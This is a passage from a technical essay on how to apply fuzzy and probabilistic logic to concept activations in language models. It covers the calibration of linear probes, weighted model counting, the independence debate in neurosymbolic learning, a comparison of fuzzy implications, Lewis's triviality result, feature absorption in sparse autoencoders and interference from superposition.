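For the colour patch on the border between red and orange, "red and red" should have the value 0.5 and "red and orange" the value 0. Probabilities can have this pattern, although nobody is uncertain about the patch. In *Vagueness by degrees*, the philosopher Dorothy Edgington (1997) applies the same structure to vagueness in general. She gives vague statements "verities", which are degrees of closeness to clear truth, and treats them formally as probabilities. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity B would have if we decided to count A as definitely true.

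Keefe illustrates this with two men, Tim and Tek, who are both borderline tall, with Tim slightly the taller. Suppose "Tim is tall" has verity 0.5 and "Tek is tall" has verity 0.45. If we count Tek as tall, we have to count Tim as tall too, so "both are tall" has verity 0.45 × 1 = 0.45. "Tek is tall and Tim is not" has verity 0, as it should, whereas taking the minimum would give 0.45. Similarly, if we count the patch as red, we can't also count it as orange, so "red and orange" has verity 0.

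It is less clear why verities should obey the laws of probability. Decock and Douven (2017) point out that Edgington does not explain this, and they try to derive the laws from how concepts relate to one another in a space of similarities. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, offer a simpler derivation. They give a weight to each way of making a vague word precise that is compatible with its meaning, and the weights add up to 1. A sentence's degree of truth is the total weight of the ways that make it true. If seven out of ten equally good definitions of "bridge" include gangways, a gangway is a bridge to degree 0.7. These degrees are probabilities by construction. For someone drifting off to sleep, "he is awake" and "he is asleep" can each have degree 0.5, while "he is awake and asleep" has degree 0 and "he is awake or asleep" has degree 1.

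Keefe objects that verities don't explain why the sorites paradox is convincing. Take the series of bridges, each a centimetre shorter than the last. On Edgington's account, each step ("if this one is a bridge, so is the next") seems true because its verity is close to 1, and the small shortfalls add up to a false conclusion. But a shorter version of the paradox uses one general premise, "anything a centimetre shorter than a bridge is still a bridge", which is just as convincing even though its verity is 0. Edgington replies that the long version is the basic one and that we should understand the general premise through its instances. Keefe finds it more plausible that we believe the instances because we believe the general premise.

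I think Keefe is right about the psychology. The objection matters less when verities are used to combine concept activations, because the degrees come from measurements and nobody has to find them convincing. It still matters for people who write rules by hand, because a general rule about a vague concept can seem nearly certain but have a verity of 0.

### Whether concept scores are calibrated

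A probabilistic logic needs scores that are probabilities and a model of how the concepts occur together, whether the scores express uncertainty or vagueness. Researchers often test whether scores can be read as probabilities with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the scores into bins, compare the average score in each bin with the share of positive cases, and average the absolute differences, giving more weight to fuller bins. If a bridge detector gives every passage a score of 0.7 and half of the passages mention a bridge, the ECE is 0.2.

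Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to detect whether an answer to a medical question is correct. On questions in the style used for training, a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one about 78% of the time. But the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over four language models and four writing styles, was 0.341, which is more than the distance between the Fréchet bounds in the running example. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from scores to probabilities on separate labelled data, reduced the average to 0.135. After scaling, only one of the 16 combinations of model and style reached 0.05, a common standard for good calibration.

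Other probes are much better calibrated. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports an ECE of at most 0.010 in a small test on four kinds of text. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), probes that estimated whether a language model had chosen the right one of two answers had ECEs from 0.018 to 0.093. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a probe that estimates whether a model's forecast is correct. Its ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. On material from two other sources, the probe's ECE was 0.064 and 0.140.

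These results show that a linear probe can be well calibrated, but not that any given probe is. They also come from probes for correctness and authorship, and a probe for "bridge" may behave differently. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly fits a separate map from scores to probabilities for every probe.

Such a map also depends on how common the concept is in the data used to fit it. Half of the answers in the tests by Mishra and colleagues were correct by design. Suppose someone calibrates "bridge" on a similarly balanced set and then uses it on passages of which 1% mention a bridge. On the balanced set, a score calibrated to 0.7 is 7/3 times as likely for a passage with a bridge as for one without. On the new passages, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so by Bayes' rule the same score gives a probability of about 2.3%.

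SAE activations are further from being probabilities, since they can exceed 1. *ConceptScope* (2025), a study of images, treats them as "unbounded confidence scores" and finds a correlation of 0.71 with another model's ratings of how well an image matches a concept. This is evidence that stronger activations go with better matches, but not that the activations are calibrated, because multiplying them all by ten would leave the correlation unchanged. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses only the presence or absence of each feature, on the grounds that the size of an activation is not yet well understood. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial data in which the true features are known, so one could measure calibration exactly, but the benchmark instead scores each feature as a yes-or-no detector, counting any positive activation as a yes.

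A feature can also activate weakly on texts about a different subject from those that activate it strongly. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one feature activates most strongly on texts about the Space Shuttle, and more weakly on texts that include other uses of "shuttle" and the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. A calibration map can allow for this because it only records what share of texts at each level of activation are about the Space Shuttle. Bricken and colleagues' count for the Arabic-script feature already gives two points on such a map.

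### Summing over possible worlds

Calibrating every concept separately does not supply the second requirement, as the travel writing and the news archive show. One could calibrate each pair directly by labelling passages for both concepts, but 1,000 concepts have almost 500,000 pairs. A joint model instead gives a probability to every possible world, which here means every combination of present and absent concepts. The probability of a formula is then the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true:

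P(φ) = Σ P(w) · φ(w),

where w runs over all worlds and φ(w) is 1 if the formula φ is true in w and 0 otherwise. This calculation is called weighted model counting. In the travel writing, "bridge or San Francisco" is true in three of the four worlds, so its probability is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8.

Weighted model counting differs from product logic even when the concepts are independent. The formula "(bridge and San Francisco) or (bridge and not San Francisco)" is equivalent to "bridge". If "bridge" has probability 0.7 and "San Francisco" has probability 0.6, weighted model counting adds the probabilities of the two worlds where the formula is true, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and gets 0.7. Applying the product connectives one at a time gives about 0.58, because the disjunction treats the two halves as independent and subtracts 0.42 × 0.28, even though they can't both be true.

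The number of worlds doubles with each concept, from four for two concepts to over a million for 20. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) states that exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. It describes two ways to reduce the computation. A program can translate the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which is fast to evaluate if it stays small, but in the worst case its size grows exponentially. Alternatively, the program can compute lower and upper limits for the probability and tighten them until time runs out.

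The sum is easy to compute for a single rule with two or three concepts but hard for large sets of connected rules. Both cases require the probabilities of the worlds. Without further assumptions, a joint model of 20 concepts has 2²⁰ − 1 free parameters, far more than anyone could estimate from labelled passages.

A pairwise model needs many fewer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) fits an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, to data on which SAE features are active together. Each feature i has a state sᵢ, which is 1 if it is active and −1 if not, and

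P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ reflects how often feature i is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together once the others are taken into account, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. For 20 features, the model has 20 + 190 = 210 numbers.

That study used the model to find groups of features that jointly represent one continuous quantity, but the model could also supply probabilities for rules. In the invented example, J is about 0.4 for the travel writing and −0.4 for the news archive, and it would be 0 if the two concepts were independent. One could estimate J once for a whole collection and then adjust the h values for each passage until the model returns 0.7 and 0.6. This assumes that the link between the two concepts is equally strong in every passage. An SAE feature can also be inactive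 when its concept is present, so the model would describe the features and would need correcting to describe the concepts.

### The dispute over independence

Many systems avoid these estimates by assuming that the concepts are independent given the input, which leaves one number per concept. This assumption is common in neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with logical rules. A network assigns each concept a probability based on the input, the program uses these to compute the probability that a rule holds, and training adjusts the network to raise that probability. Researchers have disputed since 2024 whether assuming independence is harmful in this setting.

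Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that it leads to overconfidence. In their main example, a network looks at a traffic light, and the rule is that red and green are never on together. Under independence, the rule holds with probability

1 − P(red) · P(green).

If both lights have a probability of 0.5, the probability that they are not both on is only 0.75. It reaches 1 only when at least one of the two probabilities is 0. Training therefore pushes the network towards certainty that a particular light is off, even if nothing in the image favours either light. A joint model avoids this because it can give "both on" a probability of 0 and divide the rest among the other three worlds in any proportion. The general theorem is that an independent model satisfies a rule with probability 1 only if it is certain about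 some of the concepts and their values alone guarantee the rule.

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) reply in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that the proof uses an incomplete training objective, which includes examples that obey the rule but none that break it. They represented traffic lights with images of handwritten digits, using 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and labeled each pair only by whether it obeyed the rule. When trained on both kinds of example, an independent model learned to recognize each light almost perfectly. Without the examples that break the rule, it predicted that both lights were off whatever the images showed. A network that predicted all four worlds jointly did worse than the independent model even with both kinds of example, because it put most of the probability on a single permitted world for every pair that obeyed the rule.

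The experiment shows that independence does not always prevent learning, and that a joint model can also fail. But it does not refute the point about uncertainty, because each image clearly showed a 0 or a 1. The correct answer was therefore always certain, and an independent model can easily represent certainty.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, answered with a task whose training data don't determine the concepts. The network sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and learns only whether they differ. If it mistakes every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0, its answers are still all correct. This is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong interpretation of the concepts that still gives the right answers. An independent model learned to answer correctly in all 20 training runs, but in 11 of them it swapped the digits with high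 confidence.

For two different digits, a model that recognized the ambiguity would give the worlds (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each. An independent model can't do this, because giving each digit a probability of 0.5 of being a 1 puts 0.25 on each of the four worlds and reduces the final answer to a guess. Van Krieken and colleagues prove in the same 2025 paper that an independent model can express every degree of uncertainty between the possible interpretations only if at most two worlds remain for each input and they differ in a single concept.

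On the digits, a joint model trained to spread its probability evenly over the permitted worlds had an average ECE of about 0.07 for the concepts, compared with 0.55 for the independent model. But the same joint model identified only 76% of the concepts correctly on the traffic lights, compared with over 99% for the independent model. A third model, which predicted the second concept after the first, did reasonably well on both tasks, with 89% of concepts correct on the traffic lights and an ECE of about 0.10 on the digits. Dropping independence therefore helps only with a suitable network and training objective. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes another option, which is to mix several interpretations. If one independent model assigns probability 1 to (0, 1) and another assigns probability 1 to (1, 0), their average has exactly the required uncertainty.

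In November 2026, Marra and colleagues reviewed the dispute and concluded that independence is a modelling choice, which neurosymbolic methods in general do not require. The results on shortcuts apply when a designer imposes separate, independent predictions for the concepts. They do not necessarily apply when a system's basic random choices are independent, because rules can make concepts depend on a shared cause. This conclusion seems right to me. It also explains Faronius and Dos Martires's claim that their programming language can express any distribution, which is true if the programmer adds the necessary causes.

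Probes usually learn each concept from its own labels, so the problem with training from rules matters less for them. But the limit on what independent values can express still applies. For example, if a passage describes a single bridge of unknown type, "suspension bridge" and "arch bridge" may each have a probability of 0.5. Multiplying these values gives a probability of 0.25 that the bridge is both.

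A shared cause can reproduce the travel-writing table exactly. Suppose half of those 100 passages come from guides to San Francisco. All the guide passages mention the city and 90% mention a bridge, while 20% of the other passages mention the city and 50% mention a bridge. If the two concepts are independent within each half, the probability of both is ½ × 0.9 × 1 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the separate probabilities are still 0.7 for a bridge and 0.6 for the city. With 20 concepts, a model with one yes-or-no cause has 41 numbers to estimate. It captures only the dependence that comes from that cause, so it would miss, for example, that a single bridge is seldom both a suspension bridge and an arch bridge.

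## Implication between graded concepts

The rule "bridge and San Francisco implies Golden Gate Bridge" also needs a semantics for "implies". That semantics can be used to check the rule, by measuring how well the values of all three concepts obey it, or to apply the rule, by inferring a value for "Golden Gate Bridge" from the values of "bridge" and "San Francisco" alone.

### Five fuzzy implications

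In a t-norm logic, the residuum of the t-norm T gives the value of "A implies B". If A has the value a and B has the value b, the residuum is the largest c in [0, 1] for which T(a, c) ≤ b. With any larger c, combining A with "A implies B" would give B a value above b. Solving the inequality for c gives the formula for each t-norm. For the product, where T(a, c) = ac, the residuum is 1 if a ≤ b and b/a otherwise. For the Łukasiewicz conjunction, where T(a, c) = max(0, a + c − 1), it is min(1, 1 − a + b). For the minimum, where T(a, c) = min(a, c), it is 1 if a ≤ b and b otherwise.

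Classical logic suggests another construction, because there "A implies B" is equivalent to "not A or B". One can compute this with the negation 1 − a and any fuzzy disjunction. Among the implications that van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, compare are these five:

| Implication | Construction | Formula | a = 0.70, b = 0.70 | a = 0.71, b = 0.70 |
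|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | residuum of the minimum | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 1 | 0.70 |
| Goguen | residuum of the product | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a | 1 | 0.986 |
| Łukasiewicz | residuum, and also "not A or B" | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 1 | 0.99 |
| Kleene-Dienes | "not A or B" with the maximum | max(1 − a, b) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Reichenbach | "not A or B" with the product disjunction | 1 − a + ab | 0.79 | 0.787 |

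When b is 0.70, the Gödel residuum falls from 1 to 0.70 as soon as a rises above b, so an error of 0.01 in one concept activation can make a fully satisfied rule doubtful. The same error lowers the Łukasiewicz residuum by only 0.01. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Łukasiewicz logic is the only t-norm logic in which every connective is continuous. The Goguen residuum also has a jump, but only where both values are 0. If b is 0, it is 1 for a = 0 and 0 for a = 0.001. This is awkward for SAE features, because most of them are at 0 on most tokens.

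The Kleene-Dienes and Reichenbach implications avoid jumps, but they give "A implies A" a value below 1 unless A is exactly 0 or 1. They are also unsafe for inference. Suppose A has the value 0.5 and B has the value 0. The Kleene-Dienes value of "A implies B" is then 0.5, and the minimum of that value and A is also 0.5, so applying the rule would raise B from 0 to 0.5. With the Reichenbach implication and the product, B would rise to 0.25. The definition of a residuum rules out this error.

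The Gödel and Goguen residua have a different weakness, because they can give a rule and its contrapositive different values. If negation is 1 − x, then with a = 0.71 and b = 0.70, the Gödel value is 0.70 for "A implies B" but 0.29 for "not B implies not A". Łukasiewicz implication gives 0.99 for both. Of the five, only Łukasiewicz implication is continuous, is safe for inference, and always gives a rule and its contrapositive the same value.

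In the running example, the t-norm affects the rule's value through both the implication and the conjunction in the rule's condition. Suppose "Golden Gate Bridge" has the value 0.4. Under the minimum, the condition has the value 0.6 and the rule has the Gödel value 0.4. Under the product, the condition has the value 0.42 and the rule about 0.95. Under the Łukasiewicz t-norm, the condition has the value 0.3 and the rule is completely true. Comparing a rule's values across logics is therefore a poor way to judge how well the network obeys it.

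Even a value of 1 can mean very little. "San Francisco implies bridge" has the value 1 under all three residua merely because 0.6 is less than 0.7. If someone rescales "San Francisco" by a different maximum and its value becomes 0.75, the implication's value drops to 0.7, 0.93 or 0.95, depending on the residuum. In every text, at least one of "A implies B" and "B implies A" has the value 1, however unrelated the two concepts are. Classical logic has a version of this oddity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* traces it to Hugh MacColl, who pointed out in 1908 that either "if John is a physician, then he is red-haired" or its converse would have to be true.

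### The material conditional and conditional probability

One might hope to avoid the oddity by checking a rule on many tokens instead of one. The result then depends on how one counts the tokens where the condition is false. The classical "implies", or material conditional, is true on all of them. It fails only when A is true and B is false, so its probability is

P(not A or B) = 1 − P(A and not B) = 1 − P(A)(1 − P(B given A)).

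The conditional probability P(B given A) is the share of tokens with A on which B is also true. The encyclopedia illustrates how this differs from the probability of the material conditional with the statement "if the die lands even, it lands on six". The material conditional is true for 1, 3, 5 and 6, so its probability is 2/3. Only one of the three even numbers is a six, so the conditional probability is 1/3. The probability of the material conditional is always at least as high as the conditional probability, because P(A) is at most 1.

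The gap is very large for sparse features. If "San Francisco" is active on 0.1% of tokens, the formula gives at least 1 − 0.001 = 0.999 whatever B is. "San Francisco implies haiku" would hold on at least 99.9% of tokens, and so would "San Francisco implies not San Francisco". In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, the average feature was active on less than one token in 100,000. Nearly every pair of features in such a dictionary would pass as a rule if exceptions were counted among all tokens. Averaging a residuum over all tokens has the same flaw, because the residuum is 1 wherever A is 0.

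The difference between the conditional probability and the probability of the material conditional is smaller for common concepts. In the invented travel writing, the conditional probability of a bridge given San Francisco is 50/60, or 0.83, while the material conditional has a probability of 0.9. In the news archive, these probabilities are 0.58 and 0.75.

The fuzzy implications are estimates of these two quantities under particular assumptions. Given only that A has probability a and B has probability b, the probability of "not A or B" can lie anywhere between the Kleene-Dienes value and the Łukasiewicz value. It equals the Reichenbach value if A and B are independent. The Goguen residuum is the highest possible conditional probability of B given A, because P(A and B) is at most the smaller of a and b. All of these implications depend only on a and b, so they don't distinguish the travel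 writing from the news archive.

Conditional probability is therefore the better measure of whether a rule about sparse concepts is reliable, but some familiar inferences, such as chaining two rules, can fail under it. Suppose every passage about the Bay Bridge mentions a bridge, and 99% of the passages that mention a bridge are not about the Bay Bridge. Chaining these two rules gives "if a passage is about the Bay Bridge, it is not about the Bay Bridge", which has a conditional probability of 0.

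### Lewis's triviality result

Ernest Adams proposed that the probability of a simple statement "if A, then B" is the conditional probability of B given A. In 1976, the philosopher David Lewis proved that, except in trivial cases, this cannot be the probability of an ordinary proposition, true in some possible worlds and false in others. Outside those cases, a program can't treat such rules as ordinary propositions, joining them with "and", "or" and "not" and summing over worlds as it does for other formulas.

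The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short proof. Suppose "if bridge, then San Francisco" is a proposition whose probability always equals the conditional probability, even after we learn new facts. If we learn that San Francisco is present, both probabilities become 1. If we learn that it is absent, both become 0. Before we learn either, the proposition's probability is the average of 1 and 0, weighted by how likely each case is, which is the probability of San Francisco. The conditional probability would then always equal the probability of San Francisco, so a bridge could never be evidence for the city. But in the travel writing, 60% of all passages mention the city, compared with 71% of those that mention a bridge, so a bridge is evidence for it.

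A smaller example, with three equally likely worlds, shows the obstacle without any learning. The probability that the first world is actual, given that one of the first two is, is 1/2. But every proposition is true in none, one, two or three of the worlds, so its probability is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 and cannot equal that conditional probability.

Conditional probabilities remain usable despite this result. A rule engine can store one with each rule, as long as it does not treat the rule itself as a fact with a truth value. It then lacks a general way to interpret rules inside rules, such as "if bridge implies San Francisco in this text, then the text is a city guide". In the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti proposed an alternative in which "if A, then B" takes a third truth value when A is false, like a bet that is void. The conditional probability is the share of wins among the bets that are not void.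 For thresholded concept activations, this means counting only the tokens on which the rule's condition is true.

### Chains of rules

Suppose a fact is certain and a program applies five rules in a row, each with a strength of 0.95. If each step takes the conjunction of the last conclusion and the next rule, Łukasiewicz logic loses 0.05 per step and ends at 0.75. The product ends at 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, and the minimum stays at 0.95. With a threshold of 0.95 or lower, every rule counts as true and so does the conclusion.

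| Rules in the chain | Thresholded Boolean | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | true | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 10 | true | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 20 | true | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0 |

The Łukasiewicz column matches Adams's bound, which Adams and Levine stated in 1975. Under this bound, the improbability of the conclusion is at most the sum of the improbabilities of the premises. Five material conditionals with an improbability of 0.05 each therefore guarantee the conclusion a probability of at least 0.75. The worst case can occur if, among 100 passages in which the starting fact is true, each rule fails in a different five. The number of passages in which every rule so far holds then falls to 95, 90, 85, 80 and finally 75, and the conclusion has to be true only in those 75.

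If 0.95 is instead a conditional probability, each rule fails in 5% of the passages that reach it, not in five of the original 100. On average, at least 77 of 100 passages then reach the end. The product is a guaranteed minimum even if the failures are not independent. However, the conditional probabilities must come from passages in which the starting fact is true. The Bay Bridge example violates this condition. The rule that a passage mentioning a bridge is not about the Bay Bridge holds for 99% of all such passages, but for none of those already known to be about the Bay Bridge. A rule's average reliability can therefore be misleading for the passages to which the program applies it.

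Both figures are lower limits, because a conclusion can be true even when the chain that led to it fails. The Gödel value of 0.95 would be a lower limit only if all five rules failed in the same passages. Gödel logic also leaves out the small loss from each rule when the starting fact is uncertain. If the fact has a value of 0.6, the Gödel conclusion stays at 0.6 after any number of these rules, while five rules reduce the product value to 0.46 and the Łukasiewicz value to 0.35.

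ActivationReasoning tests chains of one to five steps on puzzles that stipulate that every rule is true, so its flat accuracy across those lengths doesn't justify ignoring these losses. Rules learned from concept activations have exceptions, and a Boolean engine will carry an exception at the first step through to the last without any warning.

### Learning with fuzzy implications

Most experiments with fuzzy implications use them for a third purpose, training a network to obey rules. The size and direction of each correction during training depend on the implication's derivatives, the rates at which its value changes with a and b.

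In 2020, van Krieken and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using labels for only 1% of the images. They applied the rules to the rest. For example, the rules required that two images of a zero show the same digit, and that if one image shows a zero and a second image shows the same digit, the second also shows a zero. A network trained on the labels alone recognized 95.0% of the test digits.

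| Implication in the rules | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 97.0 |
| Reichenbach | 96.9 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 96.1 |
| none (labels only) | 95.0 |
| Goguen | 94.0 |
| Gödel | 90.6 |

Van Krieken and colleagues explain the ranking with the rule "all ravens are black". If a network classifies an object as a raven but not as black, training can lower the "raven" score a or raise the "black" score b. Lowering a is usually right, since most objects that are not black are not ravens. The Gödel residuum never lowers a, because its value does not depend on a once a exceeds b. Even if a is only 0.1 and b is 0, training raises b. The Goguen residuum also raises b in this case, with a derivative of 10, and this derivative is largest when the evidence for a raven is weakest.

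Their measurements support this explanation. When training lowered a rule's condition, at least 97% of the change, measured by size, was right. When it raised the conclusion, 85% was right with the Reichenbach implication, but only 7% with Gödel and 3% with Łukasiewicz. The Łukasiewicz implication still did well because it lowers the condition as much as it raises the conclusion.

Later experiments by Flinkow and colleagues (2023) complicate this ranking. They trained image classifiers with rules about which classes resemble each other. On pictures of clothing, accuracy was 78% without the rules, 77% with the Reichenbach implication, 65% with Łukasiewicz and 63% with Gödel. The Łukasiewicz network satisfied the rules most often, but its accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than without them. They chose the weight of the rules separately for each implication, because a poorly chosen weight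 can reverse the order of the implications.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) compares ways to compute the conjunctions in rules' conditions. In the MNIST Addition task, a network is given two digits but trained only on their sum, with rules such as "if the digits are 2 and 3, the sum is 5". It recognized 91.7% of the digits with the product, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz and 82.9% with the minimum. The minimum passes a correction only to the condition with the lowest value, which slows learning. Computing the product by adding logarithms is mathematically equivalent but gave 90.5%, so a gap of about one point means little, but the 8.8-point gap between the product and the minimum is much larger.

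None of this shows which implication best describes a trained network. Having good derivatives is a different requirement from satisfying the usual logical laws, and in the longer version of their 2020 study, van Krieken and colleagues got the largest improvements from combinations of operators that no longer satisfy those laws.

A network can also learn to satisfy a rule by making its condition false, since a material conditional is then true. Takemura and Inoue removed the labels of all sixes and instead gave the networks the rule that an image shows a 6 if it shows a 9 when turned upside down. The network trained with Semantic Loss never classified an upside-down six as a 9, so it satisfied the rule perfectly but recognized no sixes. Takemura and Inoue's own method, which computes conditions with the Łukasiewicz conjunction, recognized 92% of sixes, and the probabilistic system DeepStochLog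 recognized 98%. A high truth value for a rule is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned the concept in the rule's conclusion, unless one also checks how often the condition is true.

### When the general concept falls silent

Some implications follow from the meaning of the concepts, without any statistics. The Golden Gate Bridge is a bridge, so "Golden Gate Bridge implies bridge" should hold in every text, and one would expect the SAE features for the two concepts to satisfy it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found that features often violate such implications. In feature absorption, as the paper calls it, a general feature stays at 0 exactly where a more specific feature is active.

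The penalty that keeps SAE activations sparse causes this. Suppose "bridge" and "Golden Gate Bridge" have directions of length 1 at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. With one SAE feature for each, the total activation is 2. But if the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same state alone with an activation of √2, about 1.4. The penalty is smaller and the reconstruction is just as good, so training favours a "bridge" feature that responds to every bridge except the Golden Gate Bridge.

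Chanin and colleagues showed this effect in an artificial dataset with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four perfectly. When a specific concept occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE's feature for the general concept stopped responding whenever the specific one was present. The features for the two unrelated concepts were unaffected. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the training penalty in this setting.

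Chanin and colleagues tested real models on first letters, because anyone can check whether a word starts with S. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, one SAE feature responded to most words that start with S but not to "short", where a feature for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as the first feature's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" information. When they set the "short" feature to 0, the model became much worse at naming the letter. If they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction beforehand, setting the feature to 0 had no significant effect.

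The model therefore represented that "short" starts with S, and only the SAE's general feature missed it. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. First letters are a narrow test, but the cause applies to any pair of concepts where the general one is always present when the specific one is. The Arabic-script feature that did not activate on the prefix "al-", while another Arabic-script feature did, may be another case.

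If activations are read as truth values, no choice of implication correctly handles a token where "Golden Gate Bridge" has the value 0.9 and "bridge" has the value 0. "Golden Gate Bridge implies bridge" is then false under a threshold, 0 under the Gödel and Goguen residua, and 0.1 under the other three fuzzy implications. Over many such tokens, the conditional probability of "bridge" given "Golden Gate Bridge" would also be close to 0. If "Golden Gate Bridge" is active on 0.1% of tokens, the material conditional would have a probability of at least 0.999 over all tokens, but only because the feature is rare.

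A rule engine can avoid the problem by applying the rule instead of testing it. If its background knowledge includes "Golden Gate Bridge implies bridge", it can derive "bridge" from the specific feature and override the missing reading. Someone must first list the specific features that absorb the general one, and there may be many. The engine must also apply these rules before it evaluates any negation, or "not bridge" will be true in a text about the Golden Gate Bridge. For an important general concept, a probe may be simpler. In the first-letter test, no SAE feature matched the accuracy of linear probes.

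Researchers have also tried to remove absorption during training. *C²R* (2026) attributes it to penalties that are computed on each token separately and so don't reward a feature for responding consistently to the same concept in different texts. Adding a penalty for inconsistency significantly reduced absorption without worsening the reconstruction. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for a different failure, in which the SAE keeps "fruit" but loses "apple" and "pear". Its theory predicts this when the penalty per active feature exceeds α²k/(k − 1), where k is the number of specific concepts present and α is the size of what distinguishes each one from the general concept. "Apple implies fruit" would then never fail, because the SAE would have no "apple" feature to test it with.

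*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the implication into the SAE by arranging the features in a tree and setting a specific feature to 0 unless its general feature is active. In tests on the small language model GPT-2, this reduced absorption compared with a standard Top-K SAE, about as much as the Matryoshka SAE did, an earlier design with no explicit tree.

Cao and colleagues also show that conditional probability alone cannot identify such pairs. Earlier studies treated one feature as a special case of another if the second was active on nearly all tokens where the first was. By this test, a feature with no recognizable meaning that was active on 20% of tokens counted as the general concept for most of the interpretable features. A feature for words such as "today" and "morning" was always weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it counted as the general concept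 for a feature that responded to those two words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both features' directions to align with a probe for the specific concept.

A residuum would be a worse test, because a specific concept can be more strongly present than the general one. In the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, a specific feature occurs only when its general feature does, but by default its strength does not depend on the general feature's strength. If "bridge" is present at 0.3 and "Golden Gate Bridge" at 0.9, the Gödel residuum gives the rule "Golden Gate Bridge implies bridge" a truth value of only 0.3, although the rule always holds in the data. The benchmark can also scale the specific feature's strength with the general feature's, which may be more realistic, but the specific feature can still be stronger.

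Forcing the implication to hold can also introduce errors. If a Tree SAE's "bridge" feature fails to activate on a text about the Golden Gate Bridge, the tree sets the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to 0 as well. Both values are then wrong, even though they satisfy the implication.

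## How noise from superposition passes through a conjunction

In feature absorption, the activation for a general concept drops to 0 where it should be high. Interference usually causes much smaller errors, but they affect every concept on every token. A rule passes these errors on to its conclusion, but only some conjunctions add them up.

### The error in a single reading

Suppose, as Elhage and colleagues did, that the internal state is the sum of the directions of all active features, each with length 1 and multiplied by the feature's strength. The dot product of the state with the direction of "bridge" is then

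reading = b + Σ xⱼ cos θⱼ,

where b is the true strength of "bridge" and the sum runs over the other active features. Feature j has strength xⱼ, and θⱼ is the angle between its direction and that of "bridge". The sum is the interference.

If the directions are random, each cosine is as likely to be positive as negative, so the contributions partly cancel. Each cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For k other features at strength 1, the variances add up to k/d, so the interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). In 4,000 dimensions, this is 0.1 with 40 other active features and 0.25 with 250.

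A ReLU sets negative readings to zero, which removes some of this error, and *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) therefore describes it as an error-correction mechanism. But this correction only helps with absent features. If "bridge" has an actual strength of 0.7 and a reading of 0.6, the ReLU leaves the reading at 0.6.

Directions in real models are not random, but the estimate seems to be about the right size. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the average squared cosine between directions in the output layers of language models is roughly 1/d. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower limit for any linear readout. If F features share d dimensions, and each reading is scaled so that a feature contributes exactly its own strength to it, the average squared leak between two features is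 at least

(F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

For three features in two dimensions, this is 1/4, the square of the −0.5 in the triangle example. For a large dictionary it is close to 1/d, which random directions already achieve. Borobia and colleagues also computed the smallest leak possible with each of 40 published sets of directions, most of which came from SAEs. Every result exceeded the limit, by 0.6% to 20%, so √(k/d) is slightly too low.

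The random model has a more serious weakness when two concepts are related. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures the interference between two SAE features by multiplying the overlap of their directions by how often and how strongly they are active together. Overlapping features that never occur together don't interfere, while those that often do may reinforce each other. For example, if the directions of "bridge" and "San Francisco" have a cosine of 0.2, then "San Francisco" at 0.6 always adds 0.12 to the reading of "bridge". This error does not average out over many texts, and it makes the conjunction look truer than it is.

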